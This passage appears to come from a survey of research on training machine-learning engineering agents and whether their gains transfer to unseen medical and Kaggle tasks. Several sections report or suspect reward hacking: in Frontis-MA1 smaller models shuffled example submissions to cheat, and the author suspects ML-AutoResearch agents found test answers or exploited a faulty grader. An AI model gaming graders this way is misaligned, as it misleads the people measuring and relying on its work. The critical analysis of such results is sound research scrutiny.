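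The paper doesn't report the untrained model's accuracy on the same 91 pairs, so the transfer gain can't be calculated. If that accuracy were 54.5%, as on the corpus, the gain would be about 16 points, compared with 25 on the seen tasks. That would be substantial transfer. Testing the untrained model on these pairs would take a few minutes, at roughly 1.2 seconds per comparison.

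## MedAgentGym: unseen datasets within biomedicine

*MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer within medicine on a much larger scale than FOREAGENT's single cancer task. It trained language models on questions from eight biomedical datasets and tested them on four others. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 43.0 points on the seen datasets but only 0.2 points on the unseen ones, even though three of the four unseen datasets come from a hospital database that the model had practised on. Later results suggest that another training method transfers much better, though perhaps mostly within that database.

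### Medical questions with checkable answers

MedAgentGym contains 72,413 tasks from 12 datasets. A task is usually a single question, so a whole dataset is closer to a Kaggle competition. In most tasks, the agent looks something up in patient records. In others, it calculates a clinical score from a patient's notes, writes a bioinformatics function or repeats an analysis from a published study. Only 18 tasks involve building a predictor, such as one for a patient's risk of dying.

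Each task runs in an isolated container with the necessary software installed. The agent can request information about the data, use a terminal, run code or ask for help with an error, which GPT-4.1-mini explains in plain language. The agent has at most 15 turns and 120 seconds of running time. The grader compares the output of the agent's code with a reference answer and accepts only an exact match, except on the prediction tasks, where the score is the predictor's accuracy.

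### Imitation, then preferences

Xu and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and called the resulting models Med-Copilot. They first trained the models to imitate 2,137 successful trajectories from GPT-4.1-mini.

The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Here, each pair contrasted the code that finally solved a task with an earlier failed attempt. For a task $x$ with successful code $y^+$ and failed code $y^-$, training minimises

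$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta = 0.1$ controls how far the new model may move away from it. The model becomes more likely to write the successful code and less likely to write the failed code. GPT-4.1-mini supplied 1,646 of the pairs and the agent's own attempts supplied 2,939. Like supervised fine-tuning, DPO runs no new code during training.

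The team also trained a verifier, a separate 7B model that estimates the probability that a trajectory solved the task. With 16 attempts per task, at least one attempt succeeded on 45.0% of tasks, and the verifier picked a successful attempt on 41.7%. The success rate with one attempt was 17.0%, which matches the untrained 7B model's average on the seen datasets. So the untrained 7B model could apparently already solve many of these tasks occasionally, as the untrained model in ML-Agent could with the whale task.

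### How far apart the datasets are

The four unseen datasets differ from the training data in different ways.

| Unseen dataset | What the agent does | Shared with training | Main shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-SeqSQL | Answers a series of linked questions about patient records | MIMIC-III database and the query language SQL | Questions that build on earlier ones |
| EHRCon | Looks for contradictions between a clinical note and the database | MIMIC-III records | Kind of task |
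| MIMIC-Extract | Builds a predictor, for instance of death | MIMIC-III records, and the kind of task (from EHRSHOT) | Data type: time series |
| N-PowerAI | Calculates the sample size or statistical power of a clinical trial | Calculating from a written description (as in MedCalcBench) | Subject: trial statistics |

Two of the eight training datasets and three of the four unseen ones use MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients. The overlap is closest for EHR-SeqSQL. *MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-improving medical agents, points out that this unseen dataset uses the same version of MIMIC-III as EHRSQL, one of the training datasets. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the same size for both, with 17 tables and 1.4 million data elements. EHRSQL and EHR-SeqSQL also share two authors.

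Xu and colleagues support their division by showing that agents' trajectories on the two groups differ in complexity, number of interactions and amount of debugging. But the training datasets also differ greatly from each other in these ways. In the demonstrations, requests for information made up 71% of actions on MIMIC-III questions and none of those on medical calculations. Different trajectories show that the agent has to work differently, but not that the patients, tables or subject are new. The team also searched for matching ten-word strings to rule out contamination, which would catch a copied question but not a shared database.

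### Large gains that stay on the seen datasets

The table gives success rates in percent, or accuracy for EHRSHOT and MIMIC-Extract. "After" means after both training stages.

| Dataset | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seen* | | | | | | |
| MIMIC-III (EHRSQL) | 13.1 | 64.1 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 43.0 | 69.4 |
| eICU (EHRSQL) | 15.6 | 66.9 | 14.1 | 63.5 | 43.4 | 64.8 |
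| TREQS | 12.8 | 72.0 | 16.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 75.0 |
| MedCalcBench | 25.9 | 90.1 | 27.4 | 92.5 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| MedAgentBench | 30.4 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| BioCoder | 21.8 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 53.0 |
| BioDSBench | 10.2 | 69.4 | 16.3 | 93.0 | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| EHRSHOT | 5.4 | 29.6 | 4.5 | 43.6 | 33.5 | 87.9 |
| Mean, seen | 16.9 | 59.9 | 20.1 | 66.4 | 48.7 | 70.1 |
| *Unseen* | | | | | | |
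| EHR-SeqSQL | 42.2 | 43.4 | 46.4 | 42.2 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| EHRCon | 27.2 | 23.0 | 39.2 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| MIMIC-Extract | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| N-PowerAI | 11.7 | 14.8 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 20.7 | 33.5 |
| Mean, unseen | 20.6 | 20.8 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 31.2 | 46.3 |

(The unseen means for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are recalculated from the four scores. The paper's own averages for the proprietary models are 3 to 5 points higher than their scores imply.)

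The mean transfer gain is 0.2 points for the 7B model (95% interval about −5 to +5) and zero for the 14B model (about −6 to +6). The gains on the seen datasets are 43 and 46 points, respectively. Although there are only four unseen datasets, their results are similar enough to rule out a large benefit on datasets like these.

The gains on the seen datasets are mostly real learning, because the test questions were new in all of them except EHRSHOT, which uses the same 15 tasks for training and testing. A few results still look too good. On BioDSBench, the 14B model scored 93%, far above GPT-4.1, after training on data that included only 50 BioDSBench questions. The team apparently split these questions at random, so questions about the same study may appear in both the training and test sets. The paper also describes the trained models' scores on the seen datasets as their best test-set results,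 so picking the best version may have raised the scores slightly.

According to the abstract, the 7B model is competitive with GPT-4o. It scores 11 points higher on the seen datasets but 10 points lower on the unseen ones. A better base model would have helped more on new datasets than this training did. Qwen3-14B, a newer model without the medical training, averaged 36.7% on the unseen datasets, almost 9 points more than the trained 14B model, but only 31.6% on the seen ones.

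### The same database, but no improvement

EHR-SeqSQL is the most informative of the unseen datasets. Training raised the 14B model's score on EHRSQL's MIMIC-III questions from 17% to 65%, but its score on EHR-SeqSQL's questions about the same tables fell from 46% to 42%. This suggests that training did not mainly teach the model how the hospital's tables are related, since that knowledge should have raised both scores.

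Before training, the 7B model answered 42% of the EHR-SeqSQL questions correctly but only 13% of the EHRSQL ones. It could evidently write many useful queries already. EHRSQL's questions may be harder, but the model may also have struggled with their prompt or expected answer format, and training may mainly have fixed that. Running the trained model on EHR-SeqSQL's questions with EHRSQL's prompt would help test this.

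Two findings raise doubts about EHR-SeqSQL itself. OpenAI's o4-mini answered all 500 of its test questions correctly, although it got only 76% on the EHRSQL questions and human engineers got eight out of ten right on EHR-SeqSQL. Wang and colleagues also report that MedAgentGym computed the reference answers with the system clock. The answer to a question about the past year, for example, would then depend on the day it was computed, so a correct query could be marked wrong. But the overall result doesn't depend on this dataset. Without it, the transfer gain would be −0.1 points for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 14B model.

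The other three datasets are also weaker tests than they appear. MIMIC-Extract has only three tasks. N-PowerAI's 1,200 questions come from about 12 problems, each expanded a hundredfold by changing one attribute. EHRCon may be too hard or too ambiguous to measure small improvements, since the human engineers solved only one of six tasks and spent 40 minutes on each.

### Medical training without the coding

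The benchmark also tests transfer to a different kind of task within the same field. Other teams had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Med-Copilot's base model, to answer medical questions in words. Two of the resulting models, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and m1-7B-23K, averaged 16.1% and 12.0% on MedAgentGym's seen datasets, compared with 16.9% for the base model.

Both improved on medical calculation, where HuatuoGPT-o1 rose from 26% to 38%, presumably because knowing the clinical formulas helps. But on EHRSQL's MIMIC-III questions, their scores fell from 13% to 5% and 7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on medical question answering can reduce a model's ability to follow instructions. Medical training seems to help on tasks that need medical knowledge, but it can weaken skills the agent needs for almost all other tasks.

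### Learning from fresh attempts

Xu and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning might improve transfer. The published version of *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two methods of online reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which use fresh attempts instead of stored ones. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. The paper's conference slides give the 14B model's average on the seen datasets as 69.6% with PPO and 71.4% with GRPO, slightly above GPT-4.1.

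Lanham's *Beyond the Knowledge Limit*, which summarises the research, reports a much larger difference on the unseen datasets. The 14B model averaged 37.3% after PPO and 47.0% after GRPO, compared with 27.9% both before training and after DPO. By these figures, GRPO's gain on the unseen datasets would be 19.1 points, more than a third of its 51.3-point gain on the seen ones. This fits the ML-Agent results, where imitation alone produced almost no transfer, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards led to transfer. Lanham concludes that DPO creates a "brittle specialist" and that online exploration is necessary for transfer. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model on four datasets.

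Lanham gives only averages, so it isn't clear which datasets improved, but most of the gain probably came from the three MIMIC-III datasets. An average gain of 19.1 points over four datasets is a total of 76 points. If the 14B model had reached 36.2% on N-PowerAI, the fourth dataset, it would have matched the best score of any model in the 2025 paper, but that would account for only 15 of the 76 points. The result is therefore better evidence of transfer to new kinds of question about a familiar hospital than of transfer to a new hospital.

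### Repeated actions and missing predictors

Xu and colleagues analysed errors only for GPT-4.1, the model with the best average on the seen datasets. In 50.4% of its errors, it got stuck in a loop, repeating the same action in its final turns. Lanham's breakdown attributes another 30.4% to code that crashed while running and 15.2% to code that didn't compile. These figures don't separate seen from unseen datasets, so they can't show whether the trained models failed on new datasets because they misread the tables, lost track of linked questions or got stuck in loops.

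No model scored above 17% on MIMIC-Extract, even though always predicting survival would be right for most patients. Most attempts therefore probably produced no usable predictions. The agents' limit of 120 seconds may be part of the problem, since the human engineers, who reached 94%, took over an hour per task. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 reached 88% on EHRSHOT's prediction tasks under the same limit.

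### Holding out a hospital

Newer medical benchmarks divide their data more carefully. EHR-RobustGym, which Qiao and colleagues built from the newer MIMIC-IV records, tests whether agents notice when the records can't answer a question. It keeps six of its 51 query structures out of training and, for questions about individual patients, uses different patients for training and testing. Qiao and colleagues report that the benefits of training extend to five other patient-record benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that their agent transfers to new databases and to unseen clinical workflows, such as checking a patient's magnesium level and ordering a replacement dose. Before the final test on a new workflow, though, the agent makes some practice attempts, learns which ones failed and writes itself instructions.

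MedAgentGym's existing data would allow a cleaner test. EHRSQL has questions about both MIMIC-III and eICU, a critical-care database that covers many hospitals and organises its tables differently. Xu and colleagues could leave the eICU questions out of training and test on them instead. The query language and style of question would stay the same, so any loss of performance would mostly reflect the change of database.

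## SandMLE: training on synthetic tasks, testing on real ones

SandMLE used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, on 848 small synthetic tasks, and tested them on 22 unseen, real Kaggle competitions. Each model won between one and three more medals than before this training. The reported improvements of 20.3% to 66.9% over imitation alone amount to one or two medals, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But the medal count rose or stayed the same for every model and scaffold tested, while imitation alone made no difference on average.

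### Why the tasks have to be small

Reinforcement learning over whole attempts needs thousands of attempts, and an agent may run many programs in each. SandMLE's tasks derive from 60 MLE-bench competitions. Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash for those competitions took 196 seconds on average, so an attempt with 20 runs would take over an hour. At that speed, the runs could add up to about 7,000 hours over SandMLE's 100 training steps if each step uses 16 tasks with four attempts per task.

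ML-Agent avoided this wait by training on single steps. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) penalises running time, so the agent learns to choose quicker actions. SandMLE shrinks the data instead. The 60 competitions average 4.09 million examples each, while most of the synthetic tasks have 120 to 150. A program then takes about 14 seconds to run, which cuts the 7,000 hours to about 500.

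### From wildlife cameras to damaged roads

Language models in four roles (strategist, developer, operations engineer and technical writer) create each task. One task began as iWildCam 2019, a competition to identify animals in photographs from wildlife cameras.

1. The strategist describes the data's structure without mentioning its subject. iWildCam becomes an image-classification problem with 23 classes, most of them rare. In a table, "age" would become a positive number with a long tail of high values.
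2. It then proposes five settings that could produce data of this shape. Here, the chosen setting is a city that uses cameras on vehicles to find road damage.
3. To make the task harder, it adds noise that suits the setting, in this case motion blur.
4. It defines a hidden rule that links the features to the labels. For the road images, contrast and the amount of visible edges determine how severe the damage is, and blur turns some minor damage into "intact".
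5. The developer writes a program that creates between 50 and 200 examples. This one draws 147 images of road surfaces with cracks and potholes. They form sequences of one to five frames, with more blur in each later frame.
6. The same program sets the score thresholds. The strategist's instructions suggest always guessing the commonest class as the median, linear regression as bronze, a random forest as silver, and the best score the noise allows as gold. The road task requires 0.55 for silver and 0.68 for gold on macro-F1, a metric that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

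The operations engineer then writes the grading program, and the technical writer writes the description. Automatic checks discard tasks whose code fails or whose thresholds are out of order. Of the 1,200 initial tasks, 912 remained. The team used 848 for training and 64 for validation.

These checks establish that a task runs, but not that it is a good one. For example, a task can pass even if a dummy submission wins silver, because the submission only has to miss gold. The test sets are also tiny. The developer's instructions call for a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, which leaves around 25 road images. If the task kept all 23 classes, that is about one image per class, and a few lucky guesses could win a medal.

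Still, the tasks distinguish between models. When the team compared four models on 64 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 93% of its comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, won about 26%.

### Credit for each threshold

The thresholds let the agent earn partial credit:

$$r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1m + 0.2b + 0.2s + 0.1g$$

Here $f$ is the share of steps in which the model writes its reasoning in the required format. Each other term is 1 if the agent meets the corresponding condition and 0 otherwise: producing a valid submission ($v$), or reaching the median ($m$), bronze ($b$), silver ($s$) or gold ($g$) threshold. With perfect formatting, a valid submission below the median earns 0.4, a bronze medal 0.7 and a gold medal 1. The 30B model's average reward peaked near 0.67 during training.

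Partial credit matters because SandMLE uses GRPO with four attempts per task, and the model learns nothing from a task if all four get the same reward. When the team rewarded only formatting and gold medals, the trained models won exactly as many medals on the Lite tasks as the untrained ones, probably because gold was so rare that most groups of four differed only in formatting.

### Harder seeds, easier tests

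The 60 original competitions, or "seeds", are the 38 medium-complexity, 15 high-complexity and 7 development competitions of MLE-bench. The team tested the models on MLE-bench's other 22 competitions, which make up MLE-bench Lite, and on 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo.

Lite is easier than most of the seeds. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate was almost four times as high on Lite as on the medium-complexity competitions. So the Lite results can't show whether the models learned to solve harder problems than those behind their training tasks, or how they would do on the 53 harder competitions, where small models rarely win medals anyway.

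However, the models practised on synthetic versions, not on the seeds themselves. The real Lite tasks may well be harder than the synthetic ones. A linear regression might win bronze on a synthetic task, whereas bronze on Kaggle requires beating at least 60% of the human teams. The experiment supports the fairly modest claim that practice on small synthetic tasks helps with relatively simple real ones.

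The kinds of task in Lite were also familiar from training. Nearly half of the synthetic tasks use images and over half are classification problems, as in Lite. Some seeds are closely related to Lite tasks, such as two competitions on toxic online comments from the same organiser, although the generator removes the subject matter.

It is less clear whether the MLE-Dojo split is separate from SandMLE's seeds. Qiang and colleagues took 68 of MLE-Dojo's competitions from MLE-bench, so some could also be SandMLE seeds. The SandMLE paper describes its 62 test tasks as "additional" but neither lists them nor reports a check for overlap.

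### One to three extra medals

The main Lite results use ReAct, the same scaffold used in training. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and running code. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 seeds.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation only | SandMLE | Imitation, then SandMLE | SandMLE relative to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
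| 8B | 3 medals (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 5 (22.7%) | +66.9% |
| 14B | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | +24.7% |
| 30B | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | 6 (27.3%) | +20.3% |

For the 14B and 30B models, SandMLE's advantage over imitation is one medal. *Why Solve It Twice?* treats differences of less than 5 points on Lite as noise, and one medal is 4.5 points. The untrained 14B model's result is also unclear, because its bronze, silver and gold rates add up to six medals instead of four. Six would put it ahead of the trained model, but four is probably right, since it beat the median human entry on only four tasks.

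Part of the 30B model's gain came from finishing more tasks. It produced valid submissions on 15 of the 22 tasks before training and on all 22 afterwards. The 8B model won two more medals after training, although its valid submissions fell from 15 to 14. Imitation training before reinforcement learning raised its valid submissions to 20 but added no medals.

In ML-Agent, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning worsened performance on unseen tasks. SandMLE succeeded without prior fine-tuning, possibly because it used newer base models, trained on many more tasks or had the models practise on whole attempts.

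The comparison with imitation is not quite fair, however, because the fine-tuned models learned from 60 demonstrations, while those trained with reinforcement learning had 848 tasks and thousands of attempts. Fine-tuning on Claude's solutions to the synthetic tasks would show whether the method or the amount of training made the difference.

The agents may also have seen their test scores while working. The ReAct instructions tell the agent to grade its submission with a "Score" tool and keep improving it until satisfied. The example given is the cactus competition, which is in Lite, so the agents apparently had this tool during the test too. If the tool used the hidden test labels, the medal rates have the same problem as LoongFlow's and aren't comparable with ordinary results. Comparing trained and untrained models would still be fair, but the training may have taught the models to make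 better use of test scores, which a real user wouldn't have.

### Scaffolds not used in training

The team also tested the two larger models in AIDE and AIRA, which both search over candidate solutions, and in MLE-Agent, the simple scaffold that comes with MLE-Dojo. The Lite figures are medal rates, and the MLE-Dojo figures are HumanRank scores, the percentage of human entrants beaten.

| Test | Scaffold | Model | Untrained | Imitation only | SandMLE |
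|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | AIDE | 14B | 27.3 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Lite | AIDE | 30B | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Lite | AIRA | 14B | 9.1 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Lite | AIRA | 30B | 18.2 | 13.6 | 27.3 |
| MLE-Dojo | MLE-Agent | 14B | 9.6 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| MLE-Dojo | MLE-Agent | 30B | 29.1 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| MLE-Dojo | AIDE | 14B | 37.7 | 27.5 | 37.9 |
| MLE-Dojo | AIDE | 30B | 26.0 | 28.1 | 28.7 |

Across all seven combinations of model and scaffold on Lite, including ReAct, the untrained models won 25 medals, the fine-tuned ones 25 and the SandMLE ones 37. The SandMLE model won more medals than the untrained one in six combinations and tied with it in the seventh. Together, these results are better evidence of transfer than any single comparison, though they aren't independent, because they use the same 22 tasks and only three trained models.

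The results with the AIRA scaffold are the clearest sign that the models learned more than how to submit a valid file. Before training, the 14B model already submitted one on every Lite task with AIRA, yet training raised its medals from two to five. Training helped much less with AIDE, where the 30B model won three medals both before and after, and the 14B model's MLE-Dojo score rose by only 0.1 points.

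The reported improvement of "up to 32.4%" is the 30B model's rise from 29.1 to 38.6 in MLE-Agent. It is measured against the untrained model, whereas the 20.3% to 66.9% on Lite are measured against the fine-tuned one. Much of the rise comes from more valid submissions, which went from 71.0% to 83.9% of tasks. If failures count as zero, the average score of a valid submission rose from 41 to 46. In the other three MLE-Dojo combinations, that average fell slightly, so the whole gain there came from more valid submissions. The tasks that newly got valid submissions may have been harder, which would lower the average.

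A better scaffold can help more than SandMLE training. On MLE-Dojo, the untrained 14B model scored 37.7 with the AIDE scaffold, three times the trained model's score with MLE-Agent.

Models trained by imitation transferred worst. In MLE-Agent, the fine-tuned 30B model produced a valid submission on only 17.7% of tasks and the 14B model on 3.2%. The models had presumably learned the format of the demonstrations too rigidly. Studies of other kinds of agent have found the same problem. *Orchard* (2026) reports that Scale-SWE, a model trained to repair software in one scaffold, gave no valid output in any other.

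Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this dependence. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a 30B model fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning in one scaffold gained 13.5 points there, but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. When the training included all three scaffolds, the gains in the other two rose to 9.5 and 20.3 points, though those scaffolds were then no longer unseen. In *Harness-S* (2026), training gains also carried over to outside scaffolds, but scores there stayed below those in the training scaffold. Data-science agents may transfer to new scaffolds more easily, since *MLExpert* (2026) reports a medal rate on Lite of 69.7% in the outside scaffold Claude Code, compared with 42.4% for its base model.

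### Synthetic tasks built on real data

Synthetic tasks can be built from existing data. *MLE-Smith* automatically turns raw datasets into competition-style tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) built tasks around public datasets from Hugging Face and trained agents on them by imitation. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling*.

GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, looked for a suitable dataset for each and wrote the starting code and the grader. It then tried to solve each task and repaired or rewrote the code if something failed. This left 555 working tasks. GPT-5 made about 34,000 attempts at them, and the team kept 17,000 for training.

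Cai and colleagues tested the models on MLGym, a set of 13 tasks that includes image classification, language modelling and simple games. The score, called AUP, summarises how often a model comes close to the best result on each task. It rose from 0.911 to 0.963 for a 4B model, from 0.892 to 0.973 for an 8B model and from 0.929 to 0.984 for a 14B model. The models also improved on MLAgentBench, where the 14B model's normalised score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though results varied a lot between runs. Performance fell on some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the 4B model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 54%.

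So imitation can transfer when there are many demonstrations on many tasks, and SandMLE's 60 seem too few. But the synthetic tasks use MLGym's own interface, so the scaffold was familiar. The prompt that generates tasks also names CIFAR-10 and the IMDb film reviews as example datasets, and both appear in the tests. The team found little overlap between the descriptions of training and test tasks, but different descriptions can refer to the same dataset.

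Some of the scores are also suspiciously good. On CIFAR-10, the trained 8B and 14B models each averaged 0.667 accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.577. Two perfect scores and one failure would give exactly these figures, and the paper's ablations list an accuracy of 1.0000. In image captioning, the trained 14B model's results are also consistent with two perfect scores, which would require captions that match the reference captions almost word for word. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such scores. The trained agents may have found the test answers or exploited a faulty grader, and the untrained models' results show no sign of either. If the trained agents did so, part of the measured transfer is a better ability to cheat.

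### What tiny invented datasets leave out

A dataset of 150 examples is enough for an agent to practise reading a description, loading files, fixing errors, comparing models and submitting in the right format. These habits are useful on almost any task, and they seem to extend somewhat beyond the training conditions. The 30B model trained by imitation and then with SandMLE kept improving when allowed 30 turns instead of the 20 used in training. With more than 30, its context window filled up and it began to repeat itself.

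The tasks give much less practice with large datasets. Each program had 90 seconds to run during training and four hours in the Lite test. SandMLE also ignores attempts that exceed the time limit instead of penalising them, so the models get no direct incentive to plan their running time. A tiny dataset may even favour the wrong methods, because simple models often do best with 150 examples, while large neural networks often do best with a million.

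Synthetic data also lack many of the difficulties of real data, such as mislabelled examples, duplicate records or a column that reveals the answer. The generator can add noise, but only the kinds that the language model proposes. A program draws the images, so an agent may learn little from them about when a network trained on ordinary photographs will be useful.

The hidden rules are the most serious limitation for transfer to medicine or ecology. A quarter of the synthetic tasks have a healthcare setting, but the generator starts from an unrelated data structure and makes up a rule to fit. An agent that discovers how "blood pressure" affects the label in such a task has learned nothing reliable about patients, though it may have learned to look for relationships between variables, which is useful in any field.

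The team could test how much inventing tasks contributes by training on random samples of 150 examples from the 60 real seed tasks. These would run as quickly as the synthetic tasks and keep the real relationships in the data. If the 848 synthetic tasks still worked better, the likely reason would be their greater variety.

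## Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert: many training tasks, then tests on published science

In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 134 Kaggle competitions, which raised its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 27.3% to 51.5%. The team started with MLE-Dojo and removed the 68 competitions that are also in MLE-bench, which left the 134 used for training. These competitions have real data and real leaderboards, unlike SandMLE's tiny invented tasks.

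Two larger projects followed: Frontis-MA1 (July 2026), which used 5,758 tasks, and MLExpert (October 2026), which used far fewer tasks but longer demonstrations. Both started from the same 35-billion-parameter model and gained more than 20 points on Lite. Training also helped on problems from published scientific papers, but that test has only ten tasks, and MLExpert's training included tasks of the same type.

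### Practising where the outcome is uncertain

AceGRPO shares three authors with ML-Agent and also trains on single steps. ML-Agent's starting points came from GPT-4o-mini's stored attempts, whereas AceGRPO's come from the model in training. Whenever the model runs a program, the result becomes a new starting point, so the model practises debugging its own programs when they crash and improving them when they work.

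Many of these starting points teach the model nothing, because AceGRPO builds on GRPO, which needs some attempts (here out of eight) to do better than others. AceGRPO therefore favours starting points with a high value of

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \sigma_x\,(1-\mu_x)$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\mu_x$ are the standard deviation and mean of the rewards from the latest eight attempts. The value is zero if every attempt crashes and close to zero if every attempt is nearly perfect. It is highest where the model sometimes succeeds and still has room to improve.

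Plain GRPO on the same competitions reached a medal rate of only 34.8%, and imitating successful steps from AceGRPO's own training reached 36.4%. Removing the preference for uncertain starting points lowered the full method's rate to 42.7%, and removing the growing pool lowered it to 45.5%.

Two details may make the 51.5% look slightly better than it should. The paper's text gives 400 training steps for every version, but its list of settings gives 520 for the main run, which would be 30% more than the alternatives got. Cai and colleagues also used the test tasks to choose a weight in the reward, comparing three values by their medal rates on MLE-bench and keeping the best. The choice mattered, since the three values gave 37.3%, 29.5% and 19.7% after 200 steps.

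Still, a gain of 24 points is well beyond the variation between the three test runs, and it doesn't come only from submitting valid files. The trained model's first valid submission won a medal 27.3% of the time, as often as the untrained model's final one, and it arrived after an average of 3.7 steps instead of 18.5. Further search added 24 points for the trained model and 17 for the untrained one.

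### Four operations on programs

In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,758 executable tasks: 156 chosen by hand from papers and benchmarks, 2,240 converted from Kaggle competitions, and 3,362 built from Kaggle datasets with the MLE-Smith pipeline. They then used a language model to screen the tasks for problems such as leaked answers, too little data, or targets that a trivial rule could predict. Classification and regression make up 87% of the collection.

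The model learned four operations:

- Draft: write a first program from the task description.
- Improve: revise one working program.
- Debug: repair a program that failed.
- Combine (the paper's "crossover"): merge the strengths of two programs.

Each operation is a single request. The model receives the task, the relevant programs and their output, and returns one complete new program. A separate search program, OpenMLE-Evo, chooses the next operation and which programs to use. It gives priority to programs with high scores, but also gives weight to recent progress and unusual methods. The model therefore learns the four operations that the search program will request during the test, but never learns to plan a whole attempt.

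The model first learned to imitate 26,259 examples, almost all from the larger model GLM-4.7. Of these, 74% were drafts and only 3% were combinations. Another language model filtered the longer sequences of edits, keeping only the steps whose contribution survived in the final program.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model wrote 16 programs for each request. A search needs only one excellent program, so the team gave most of the credit to the best ones. Program $i$ received the weight

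$$A_i \approx \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\beta r_j)} - 1$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of programs in the group. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the credit on fewer programs. The team set $\beta$ so that the credit was about as concentrated as if half of the programs had shared it equally. It also rescaled each task's rewards to the range of scores the model was currently reaching, so that small differences between good programs still counted.

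In early experiments, some smaller models cheated on hard tasks by shuffling the rows of the example submission and handing it in. The team then had another model, o3-mini, check each program for cheating before it ran. Programs that cheated got a reward of −0.5 and did not run.

### What 5,758 tasks added

Frontis-MA1 had a medal rate of 60.6% on Lite, compared with 39.4% for the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using the same search program. Each model had three runs, with 12 hours per task on a graphics card limited to 12 GB of memory. The trained model won 14 more medals in 66 attempts, with gains on every data type: two on images, four on text, one on tables, four on audio and three on tasks that mix data types. Valid submissions rose by only two per run, while medals rose by almost five, so many of the extra medals must have come from better solutions.

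Frontis-MA1 also did better than GLM-4.7, its main teacher, which won medals in 51.5% of attempts with the same search program. This suggests that reinforcement learning improved the model beyond what imitation achieved, although training on only the teacher's best work may also have helped. The main results don't include a score for the model after imitation alone, which would show whether reinforcement learning made a difference.

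The team repeated the training on a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. AceGRPO had started from the same model, which makes the comparison unusually direct. AceGRPO raised the model's result from 27.3% to 51.5% with 134 tasks, while the Frontis-MA1 method raised it from 34.8% to 53.0% with 43 times as many. The two projects used different scaffolds and training methods, so the extra tasks may still have helped. But if the number of tasks were the main limit on transfer, the second result should have been much higher.

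*Frontis-MA1* also reports a medal rate of 71.2% with an enhanced search program, which runs searches in parallel and supplies general lessons from public competition materials. The paper gives no score for the untrained model with this program, so it's unclear how much of the 71.2% is due to training. The program also helped models without this training, such as GLM-5.2, whose medal rate rose from 62.1% to 66.7%.

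### One reward for everything between two results

MLExpert started from the same Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model but learned to run the whole attempt itself. Its scaffold provides tools for writing code, running experiments and going back to earlier versions, and the model decides what to do next.

*MLExpert* converted 154 further Kaggle competitions into tasks and added the 134 from MLE-Dojo. It also built scientific tasks, which matter for the transfer test below, from 164 papers in the Nature family of journals.

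In the first of two fine-tuning stages, the model imitated general coding and tool use. In the second, it imitated 636 long attempts by GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, 412 on machine-learning tasks and 224 on scientific ones. The team discarded machine-learning attempts that never beat 40% of the leaderboard. If an attempt reached a good solution and then got clearly worse, the team cut most of the decline so that the model wouldn't imitate it.

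Reinforcement learning came next. A long attempt contains many experiments, each of which depends on several earlier decisions, such as inspecting the data, diagnosing an error and rewriting a function. MLExpert's method, called Windowed Interaction RL (WIRL), groups all decisions between one experiment's result and the next. Every decision in the group gets the same reward:

$$R_m = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{the model's actions caused an error} \\ -0.6 & \text{no such error, but nothing to score} \\ -0.4 + T_m & \text{valid submission without a medal} \\ 1 + T_m & \text{bronze or silver} \\ 2 + T_m & \text{gold} \end{cases}$$

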